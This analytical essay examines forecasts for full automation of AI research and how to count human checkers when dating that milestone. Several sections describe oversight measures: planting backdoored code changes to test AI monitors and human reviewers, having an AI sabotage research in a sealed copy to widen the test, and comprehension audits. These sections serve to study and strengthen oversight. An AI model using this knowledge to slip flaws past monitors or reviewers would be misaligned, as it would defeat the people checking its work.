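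### Does the forecast in *AI 2027* ignore the slowest task?

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argues that the scenario's forecast depends on almost everything in AI research speeding up together. By his reading, the forecasters estimated that people would need well over a century without AI's help to develop artificial superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task). They fitted this work into a few years by assuming that AI would multiply the pace of research by 5 at the superhuman coder milestone, then by 25, 250 and eventually 2,000.

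Newman gives an example with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1 percent of the workload. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can't speed up by more than a factor of 100.

The forecasters had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that an AI that was no faster at running experiments but much better at choosing them could still more than double the pace, because it would waste fewer experiments. Newman agrees that strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. But he doubts that this works for every bottleneck, especially since choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

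Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that the milestones already include the slowest task. A superhuman AI researcher has to match the best people even at the activities that would otherwise hold research back, and it has to work 30 times as fast. Newman's last 1 percent therefore also speeds up 30 times, and the limit rises from 100 times to 3,000 times. Newman conceded that his argument rested mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. They still disagreed about how long AI would take to reach the milestones and how much shortages of computing power would slow research afterward.

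Greenblatt's reply depends on AI taking over the slowest task, so it doesn't apply when a company requires a person to check the results. The checking then stays at human speed even if AI could do it better, and Newman's original arithmetic is correct.

The forecast's larger multipliers leave very little time for human review. If a project would once have taken a year, or about 2,000 working hours, making it 25 times as fast leaves at most 80 hours for review, even if everything else is instantaneous. A 250-fold speedup leaves at most 8 hours, and a 2,000-fold speedup leaves at most one. A company might check a year's worth of research properly in 80 hours, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it in one hour.

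### The slow corporation

Greenblatt has also tried to estimate how fast research would go with no people involved. He imagines three companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but a fifth of the staff, none of them above median ability, and a fiftieth of the time, or about a week for each of NormalCorp's years. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, all as good as the best human researchers and working 50 times as fast.

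Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match SlowCorp's progress. If removing labor slows progress that much, he argues, adding a similar amount should speed it up about as much, unless the world is at exactly the point where extra labor stops being useful. He concludes that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

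One critic pointed out that SlowCorp does badly partly because today's methods suit today's mix of people and computers. A large training run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. If every company had always worked under SlowCorp's constraints, researchers would have developed methods that fit them, and SlowCorp's handicap would be smaller. By Greenblatt's reasoning, AutomatedCorp's advantage would then be smaller too. Another critic expected a speedup closer to 10x than 20x, because 1,000 research groups working in parallel might keep rediscovering the same 20 insights.

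Even at the lower estimate, human review would slow research substantially. In the two hours a person spends checking a result, one of AutomatedCorp's AI researchers could do 100 hours of human work. If its research would go 20 times as fast with no people involved, a review share of 2 percent would reduce that to about 14 times, and a share of 10 percent to about 7.

### Agents that wait 80 percent of the time

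The best-known measurement of how long agents wait for people comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions went to waiting for human input (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) specifies that the figure is for interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that run in the background without anyone to answer them.

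Waiting takes up 80 percent of each session's time, so by Amdahl's law, removing it could make each session five times as fast. Anthropic as a whole would not necessarily speed up that much, because one employee can have many sessions open.

Suppose an engineer needs 12 minutes to read what an agent has done and tell it what to do next, and the agent then works for 12 minutes. With two sessions, the engineer alternates between them and is never idle. More sessions would make each agent wait longer without getting any more done.

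| Sessions open | Share of each session spent waiting | Speedup that the waiting seems to imply | Agent work done per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 1 hour |
| 5 | 80% | 5 times | 1 hour |
| 10 | 90% | 10 times | 1 hour |

The engineer can double the implied speedup by opening five more windows. So the 80 percent figure depends on both how many agents people keep open and how much they slow the work. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and an engineer may open a session before lunch because it can wait.

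People also do much more than check results. An agent may be waiting for someone to assign its next task or decide which experiment to run. Removing that wait would mean letting AI set the research direction too, and the agents might then spend the saved time on the wrong problem.

Other delays would remain without human review. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed agents that built 11 features for a phone app overnight. A Claude session managed them, approved their plans and merged their work, and two AI reviewers checked each change. Even so, the model was working for only 26 percent of the 14.6 hours. The rest of the time included test suites, software builds, checks in a phone simulator and idle time between an agent's turns. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one developer's app, and the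 agents worked one at a time, but AI research also involves tests and experiments that take a long time to run.

Five times as much agent work wouldn't produce five times as much progress. The extra work would use computing power that the company also needs for experiments, and much of the work would be on less valuable tasks. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

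The study still provides good evidence that people's attention is scarce. Wilmers and colleagues call it the bottleneck for agent output. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whether the problem is serious or trivial. People then lose time finding out which requests matter.

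### Twice the progress with people still involved

Anthropic has sped up a good deal despite this bottleneck. METR based its November estimate of a doubling partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did over the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current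 acceleration.

If research speed doubles while review takes as long as before, review could have taken any share of the original time below 50 percent. Everything else must now be 2.25 times as fast if that share was 10 percent, and 6 times as fast if it was 40 percent.

But researchers' work must have sped up more than overall progress has, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that labor must speed up roughly 4 to 9 times to double progress. She puts the current labor speedup at perhaps 10 times, since the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

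Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a formula for the same relationship. If people work *L* times as fast and have *C* times as much computing power for experiments, algorithms improve *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. If people work 4 times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress overall is about 1.75 times as fast. To double the overall rate, people would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

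These estimates put a rough limit on how much human review there can be. By Amdahl's law, labor can be 5.3 times as fast only if the tasks people still do at their old speed took less than 19 percent of the original working time. For a tenfold speedup, those tasks must have taken less than 10 percent. These tasks include directing research and attending meetings as well as checking.

The limit is loose for several reasons. Redwood Research also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would require labor speedups of about 21 and 4, respectively. If AI caused only part of the doubling, the speedup was smaller and people's share could be larger. AI also lets one researcher run several projects at once, which Amdahl's law for a single project ignores. Still, a doubling would be hard to explain if people were checking everything as thoroughly as before.

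People who check AI research probably aren't limiting its speed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that engineers' code commits (saved batches of changes to the codebase) rose fivefold in six months. If reviewing them had taken 10 percent of an engineer's week at the start, reviewing them to the same standard would now take half the week. But automatic reviewers now do some of that work, and people mostly step in when something looks wrong.

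This may also explain how human attention can be the bottleneck for agent output even though METR found nothing that would stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how it treated human review. But unlike a shortage of chips, this limit can be relaxed whenever a company likes by having people check less.

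## How much does the counting rule move the forecast date?

Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think a milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median wait. She expects AI research to reach adequacy, where AI can make some progress without people, within a couple of years. She expects parity, where losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, about another couple of years later, and supremacy, where removing the people would speed research up, within one more year. Counting from 2026, that means parity around 2030 and supremacy by about 2031.

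The counting rule has a large effect, proportionally, only when the milestone is near. If a stricter rule adds two years, an expected wait of one year triples, while an expected wait of 20 years grows by only a tenth.

The forecasts in Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's productivity claims follow the same pattern. The author's median is four years for an "Automated Coder" and five years for parity across AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If AI had really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the post's author would have expected the two milestones in about 1.3 and 2.5 years. The gap between them grows only from 12 months to about 14, but choosing the later milestone lengthens the wait by 25%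 in the first case and nearly doubles it in the second.

### A threshold and a floor

Cotra's line for full automation of AI research is a slowdown of less than 25 percent if the leading company's technical staff left. Someone who wants to count even slightly useful checkers as research labor might set the line at 1 percent. To compare the two dates, suppose that removing the people costs 100 percent of progress at first, and that this loss halves every *h* months as AI improves. After *t* months:

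progress lost = 100% × 2^(−t/h)

If the loss halves every *h* months, it reaches 25 percent after 2*h* months and 1 percent after about 6.6*h* months. The stricter 1 percent line therefore comes *h* × log₂(25), or about 4.6*h*, months later. If *h* is six months, a value chosen only for illustration, the delay is about 28 months. It would be about 14 months if *h* were three months, and more than four and a half years if *h* were a year.

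The model assumes that people's contribution can shrink toward nothing. But suppose a rule forbids the company to use the riskiest 5 percent of its results without a human signature. As long as the rule stays in force, removing the people costs at least 5 percent of progress, and only the other 95 percent keeps halving. With *h* at six months:

| Progress lost if the people leave | Months to get there, no required review | Months to get there, required review worth 5% |
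|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 13 |
| 10% | 20 | 25 |
| 6% | 24 | 39 |
| 5% | 26 | never |
| 1% | 40 | never |

The signature rule delays reaching the 25 percent line by about six weeks. The 1 percent line can't be reached until the company repeals the rule, so a forecast for that line depends on when the company will do so and hardly at all on the speed of AI progress.

The halving curve also never reaches zero, so it can't represent supremacy, where people have become a hindrance. Cotra's guesses imply a much steeper drop. Her 25 percent line falls somewhat past parity, and she expects supremacy within a year of parity, so the loss would go from 25 percent to 1 percent in less than 12 months. In the model, that requires *h* to be under 2.6 months. She expects this speed because AI at parity would amount to millions of researchers in place of today's thousands, and they would quickly improve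 the AI that competes with the remaining people. If she is right, the choice between 25 percent and 1 percent moves the forecast date much less than the six-month example suggests, unless a rule sets a floor on the loss.

OpenAI's published figures give some idea of how fast people's share of the work can fall, though they measure hours and not lost progress. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked until June 2026. By mid-August the organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues give 5.7 for November. People's share of the hours therefore fell from at least half to 24 percent and then to 15 percent. Between August and November it fell at a rate that would halve it about every four months.

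This is a poor substitute for *h*. A company can double its agents' hours by giving them less valuable work, and people can matter a great deal even if they work a small share of the hours. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. If the people left, the loss would probably be much larger than 15 percent.

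### What the current dates refer to

The most discussed recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They describe this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

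That description is easier to satisfy than the wording in *AI 2027*, which required AI to be able to do the best researcher's whole job. The description compares AI alone with people alone, but a company where only checkers remain uses both together. Suppose the best human team without AI makes 100 units of progress a month, AI alone makes 120, and AI with careful checkers makes 255. The company has reached the milestone, because 120 is more than 100. But it would lose 53 percent of its progress if its checkers left, so it would be well short of Cotra's threshold.

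The halving model roughly estimates how much later Cotra's line would come. With *h* at six months, the loss takes about 6 months to fall from 53 to 25 percent and about 34 months to fall from 53 to 1 percent. If the company reached the AI Futures Project's milestone at the end of 2027, it would cross Cotra's line in mid-2028 and the 1 percent line in late 2030. With *h* at 2.6 months, it would cross the 1 percent line in early 2029.

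Uncertainty about the evidence is also large. Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast the same milestone. Extrapolating what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Extrapolating AI's improving ability to choose good experiments gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. These dates span about 16 months, even though the definition of the milestone stays the same.

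Another of their methods extrapolates Anthropic's automation levels, by which Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, and gives a date of late 2027. It uses a measure of how involved people are to predict when AI will be able to do the work. If Anthropic kept people involved by policy, the levels would stop rising, and the method would give a date later than when AI gained the ability.

New evidence has moved these forecasts about as far as a new counting rule might. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. Comparing only the April and November dates understates how much he changed his mind, because the November date is for a harder milestone than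 an Automated Coder, which only has to outdo people at programming.

The November change is based mainly on METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of that acceleration. He also points out that the report is evidence about automating AI research, not about superintelligence, because a superhuman AI researcher might still lack data from other fields. The first objection, if correct, would push back the date of fully automated research under every counting rule, while the second affects only forecasts of what comes afterward.

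Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also distinguishes the time until an AI system has a particular ability from the time until people are "functionally out of the loop". A checker who approves everything without reading it is already out of the loop in that sense.

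In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecasts what AI will be able to do. He thinks AI as good as the best people at AI research is only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward that target and that the system would "work under human supervision". In September it reported that it had met its earlier target, an automated research intern that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

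Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect to complete handoff between 2027 and 2028, and OpenAI's post is one of the two sources they cite. But OpenAI plans to keep human supervisors, and handoff isn't complete while people still supervise the research. Even if OpenAI meets its target exactly, complete handoff could still be years away.

A forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, can be read in two ways. *Import AI 455* (Clark, May 2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also gives his figure of 30 percent for 2027. "No-human-involved" seems to rule out checkers, but Clark explains the phrase as AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which AI could be capable of while people still checked all of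 its work. His evidence supports the second reading better, since most of it is benchmark results, which measure what AI can do, not what companies let it do.

It is harder to get a forecast date from Clark's October statements. In *Import AI 477* (2026), he writes that the world is in "the early stages of the singularity", a condition that no one could date precisely. The same month, Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), a Hindi news report, reports him saying that AI could improve itself by 2027. By a loose definition of self-improvement, this has already happened, since AI writes most of the code for new models under human supervision.

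| Forecast | Date | Milestone | Can checkers remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best people without AI | Yes, even very useful ones |
| Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years | AI as good as the best people at AI research | Yes, but AI could do their job |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 (a target) | An automated researcher under human supervision | Yes, by design |
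| Clark, May 2026 | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | "No-human-involved" research by AI that could build its successor | No on the literal wording, yes if only ability counts |
| Planned Obsolescence | Parity around 2030 | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | Yes, if they add less than the AI does |
| Pistillo and colleagues | 2027 to 2028, attributed to the companies | AI develops its successors with no human involvement | No |

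The last two columns show that the forecasts are mostly for different events, so the similar dates, mostly 2027 or 2028 with Cotra's a little later, don't mean that the forecasters agree. Cotra's parity closely resembles the AI Futures Project's milestone, so the gap of about two or three years between those two forecasts is a real disagreement. OpenAI's target has nearly the same date as complete handoff, even though it includes supervision, which complete handoff forbids.

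### The survey with a 69-year gap

Forecasters had trouble with definitions before anyone was checking AI research in bulk. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the even-odds date was 2116.

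An occupation is made up of tasks, so the forecast date for machines doing every occupation should be no later than the date for machines doing every task. Law and custom don't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps people who picture a whole job include things they leave off a list of tasks, such as noticing that something is wrong or taking the blame for it. The survey can't confirm this, but a checker's work consists largely of such things. Forecasts about "all research tasks" and "the job of a researcher" could differ for the same reason.

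Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, notes that individual researchers' predictions for when AI will do all of an AI researcher's tasks ranged from years to centuries. Owen interviewed eight researchers to find out why such predictions differ. They described the work similarly, as a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results in which coding and debugging take most of the time. They disagreed mainly about when AI would be good enough at engineering.

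Events have settled part of that disagreement. The two most optimistic people expected that within five years, agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Two years after that forecast, OpenAI reported an automated intern that does roughly this. At the other extreme, one person had called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. But forecasters can't use better evidence about engineering to decide whether the person who approves it counts as remaining research labor. As forecasts of ability move closer together, the counting rule accounts for a larger share of the remaining difference.

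### How long people might stay after AI can manage without them

The date of complete handoff depends on when AI can do all the research and how long companies keep people involved afterward. Competition is the main reason to expect that period to be short. By Amdahl's law, each human step a company removes speeds up research more than the last. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies expect an early advantage in AI that builds its successors to grow into a lasting lead.

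The pressure to drop human review depends on how much it slows a company down and how far ahead that company is. Suppose the leading company is 12 months ahead of a rival that has no human review. If review holds the leader to 80 percent of the rival's speed, the rival needs 60 months to catch up, so the leader can keep its checkers for a long time without losing its lead. If review holds the leader to half the rival's speed, the rival catches up in 24 months, and at a tenth of the rival's speed, in just over 13 months.

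Competition matters even more under Cotra's definition, because it applies to whichever company is ahead at the time. In the last case, the original leader could keep all its checkers and the milestone could still arrive once the rival took the lead.

Competition should lead companies to drop rubber-stamp review first, and careful review only once AI reviewers catch about as many problems. A company loses nothing by dropping rubber-stamp review, but if it drops careful checkers too early, a more cautious competitor could pull ahead.

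Law could keep people involved in AI research much longer. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of the reason to drop human checkers, and it would still apply after AI became good enough to work without them. Such rules have some support in the industry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. But a national rule would leave companies in other countries free to go faster, and a government that feared losing its lead might relax it.

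Liability could keep human checkers in place even if no law requires them. If an automated training run produces a model that causes serious harm, courts, insurers and customers will want to know who approved it. A company may therefore keep a person approving runs for years after that person has stopped improving the research. This would delay complete handoff and any milestone that literally requires no human involvement, but it would not change the date of a superhuman AI researcher.

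Distrust is the best reason for a long wait, since it can be justified even when AI performs very well. One researcher Owen interviewed described an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed, leaving the researcher to decide whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Clark gives a longer-term example. If a method for keeping AI to its intended goals is 99.9 percent accurate and the errors compound with each generation of models, accuracy falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 61 percent after 500. A company that took this seriously would want someone outside the loop to check the work, although that person would need to be able to recognize the errors.

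OpenAI's behavior this summer is evidence that a company will accept some delay for safety. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. That is short compared with the years by which some definitions move the forecast date. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence of critical hacking ability. In the training runs it analyzed, computing power for models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week. But about 85 percent of the computing power that class had lost went to other models, so total use barely changed. This suggests that a review rule covering only the most powerful models would shift some research to other models rather than slow all of it.

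Rubber-stamp review of ordinary research will probably disappear within months of becoming a nuisance, and much of it may already be gone. Human approval of large training runs and deployments seems likely to last much longer, because those decisions are rare enough that reviewing them takes only a few hours, and mistakes have serious consequences.

The wait could also be negative. A company that was behind a rival or had misjudged its AI reviewers might stop using people to check research before AI could match their checking. Forecasters who treat the end of human involvement as proof that the technology has arrived would then record the milestone too early.

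The dates from Patel and the AI Futures Project therefore depend on technology, and the AI Futures Project explicitly sets aside a substantial deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's target also depends on technology, with supervision assumed throughout. A date for complete handoff depends on institutions as well, since companies and governments have to give up their role before it happens. The date for passing Cotra's test depends mostly on technology if removing the staff also removes the signature rules, and partly on institutions if the rules stay.

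Suppose Clark's figures, a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, refer to when AI will be able to do research without people. If companies always kept people involved for exactly one year after that, the chance of research with no human involvement at all by the end of 2028 would be 30 percent instead of 60, even though the AI would be the same.

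## How can a milestone be written so that the case of the checker is settled?

A forecaster can avoid deciding whether checkers count as research labor by asking separately when people will stop producing research and when their checking will stop affecting which results a company accepts. These events could be years apart, and a single date for "full automation" doesn't show which of them has happened.

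*Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends milestones that are unambiguous and easy to evaluate, and that relate to important events in AI's progress. The second condition is easier to meet than the first. For example, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), defines fully automated AI research as the point at which AI systems run the entire process. That would be an important event, but the definition leaves open whether a person who approves the results is running part of the process.

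### Tracing who produced a result

One way to find out whether people still produce research is to look at how they spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose time-tracking software that would use AI to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories. Some cover research itself, such as writing code or designing experiments. Others cover work with AI, and these separate directing a coding assistant from reviewing its output. Outside organizations could build the software, and companies would run it and report the median and mean share of time in each category.

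The median can be misleading. If 80 of a laboratory's 100 researchers only review and the other 20 spend half their time designing experiments, the median share of time spent on design is zero, but the mean is 10 percent.

Time is also a poor measure of direction-setting. An hour spent choosing experiments on Monday may determine what hundreds of agents do until Friday, but it is only 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. The software would not record the hour at all if the researcher made the choice on a walk.

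A better method would be to trace a random sample of the results a company has used back to whoever chose the question, designed the experiment and did the work. The hour on Monday then counts toward every result that came from it. Chan and colleagues have drafted survey questions about high-stakes decisions that could help, such as whether people chose among options that AI generated or adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They suggest adding the survey to the sign-off for training runs. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. They may also be wrong without knowing it, like the analysts in Anthropic's trial who mostly regarded the agent's recommendation as their own.

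### Planting errors

To measure whether checking changes anything, auditors need to know which results are flawed. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws among the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and recording how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

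The counting rule depends on people's catch rate on flaws that the AI reviewers passed. If auditors plant 200 flaws, AI reviewers stop 160 and people stop 10 of the remaining 40, that rate is 25 percent. The combined miss rate is 15 percent, which matters to a safety regulator but doesn't isolate what people contribute, because it would be the same if the AI reviewers had stopped 170 and the people none.

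The test must include sound work too, because a person who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw. The gap between the rejection rates for flawed and sound work shows how much people are verifying.

Small tests prove little, because a checker who catches 5 percent of flaws has about a 60 percent chance of missing all 10 flaws planted in a test. Auditors would have to plant 59 flaws and see the checker miss every one to rule out a catch rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent or more would take 299.

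Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results probably overstate how much checkers catch on an ordinary day. Auditors also can plant only the flaws they think of. Chan and colleagues suggest widening the range of flaws by instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems. But sabotage may not resemble honest mistakes, such as an experiment that runs perfectly and measures the wrong thing. In a live test, someone also has to remove every planted flaw the checkers miss before it reaches a training run.

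Outsiders would need a lot of access to run such tests. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI, the US government's AI standards center, to develop a reporting standard, and independent assessors to examine what companies report. They doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

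### Asking people to explain the work

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues compare it to an oral thesis defense. Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a change to a training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions, even if hundreds of agents worked on it.

The auditors, ideally outsiders with access to the company's code and records, choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output rises while its review comments fall. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the team answers questions, using AI only to find and display the team's work. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no one has to know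 everything. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, code and process, and good familiarity with the findings. It doesn't have to explain the model's behavior any better than the rest of the field can.

A team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fixes a gap in a less critical area by a deadline. If a team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not punish anyone for a poor result.

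If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Nobody has yet tried the method at an AI company, and the grading criteria are untested.

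Two fictional examples in the proposal show what an audit measures. In one, a team built a system that automatically picks the best version of a model from many training runs. The team's leader says the system excludes runs that stop early, but the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so the system could pick one of them. The team fails the audit, even though people reviewed every code change. In the other, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second number. The engineer can't justify discarding the first result but understands what was done and what remains unexplained, so the team passes.

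The second team passed its audit even though its analysis was flawed, so an audit isn't a direct test of checking. Audits are better at testing claims that someone directed the work. A person who chose an experiment can usually explain the alternatives and why they seemed worse, while someone who accepted the AI's first suggestion may only be able to repeat its argument, so auditors need to ask follow-up questions. In the first example, the team's mistake was discovered only when the auditor asked to see the code.

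### Withholding review from some of the work

No company will fire its whole technical staff to carry out the removal test from Planned Obsolescence, but a company could remove one role from part of its work. For example, AI reviewers could examine every result, and a randomly chosen half could also go to a person. If 2,000 results with human review turn out to have 60 serious defects and 2,000 without it have 100, human review was preventing about 40 percent of the defects that AI reviewers missed.

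Chan and colleagues propose a similar experiment that compares AI working alone with teams of people and AI. If the people mainly oversee the AI, better results from the teams would show that oversight still helps. How much it helps would depend on the tasks and the people's expertise.

Without the coin flip, such comparisons can mislead. Companies could keep records of whether a person reviewed each AI output and what defects turned up later, as Chan and colleagues recommend. But if a company sends its riskiest work to human reviewers, the reviewed work may have a defect rate of 4 percent and the unreviewed work 2 percent, even if the reviewers are excellent. A natural experiment, in which a company drops human review from one line of research for its own reasons, has a similar problem because the company will probably choose the line where it expects review to matter least.

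Randomizing individual results can also make human review look less useful than it is, because errors in unreviewed results can spoil reviewed ones that build on them. A company could randomize whole lines of research instead, but if it has only ten, one bad project could decide the outcome. The company also has to wait for hidden errors to surface while its AI keeps improving. Testing reviewers with planted flaws gives an answer within weeks, so it is a better basis for dating the milestone. A removal trial can then show how much catching flaws helps the research.

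### A resolution text with two dates

A forecasting question based on these measurements could use the following text:

> The question applies to the company whose models rank first on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the start of the quarter, and it covers everyone who works on its research, including contractors. People produce research when they choose a question or experiment, do part of the work, or tell AI how to change it, in a way that affects the result. They check research when they accept it, reject it or point out an error. The production date is the last day of the first quarter in which people helped produce no more than 5 percent of the research results the company used. Independent auditors estimate this share from a random sample of at least 300 results. The checking date is the last day of the first quarter in which the rate at which people reject work with planted flaws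 is less than 5 percentage points above the rate at which they reject sound work. Auditors use only flaws that the company's AI reviewers have passed, and they count a result as rejected if anyone rejects it. The condition must also hold for severe flaws alone. Approving a budget, training run or deployment is neither production nor checking, and a rule that requires a signature affects neither date. If auditors lack the access they need, they record no date for that quarter.

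The two 5 percent thresholds are as arbitrary as Cotra's 25 percent, and forecasters could choose others. Under the condition on severe flaws, a reviewer who rarely catches anything but occasionally prevents a disaster still counts as research labor.

A forecaster who thinks checkers never count can use the production date. A forecaster who counts checkers only if they keep bad work out can wait until both dates have passed. Neither date marks complete handoff, which also requires that no human approval step remains.

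The table applies the text to four hypothetical laboratories, each with only one kind of person left.

| Who is left | Results people helped produce | Planted flaws rejected | Sound work rejected | Production date reached? | Checking date reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0% | 40% | 10% | Yes | No |
| Rubber-stamp reviewer | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Signatory required by rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
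| Director who also reviews | 100% | 40% | 10% | No | No |

The director picks 5 of the 40 experiments that agents propose each Monday. Every result depends on her choices, so people still help produce all of the research, even if choosing takes her only an hour a week. If she kept choosing experiments but stopped reading the results, the laboratory would reach the checking date first.

The careful reviewer could also become a producer. A reviewer who notes that an experiment uses the wrong baseline is checking, but one who tells the agent which baseline to use instead is producing. If such instructions affected more than 5 percent of results, the laboratory would not reach the production date.

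The signatory is the hardest to classify. If she rejects four sound proposals before the AI suggests one she likes, she is choosing experiments as well as authorizing them, and auditors should treat her as a director.

### Ways to game the count

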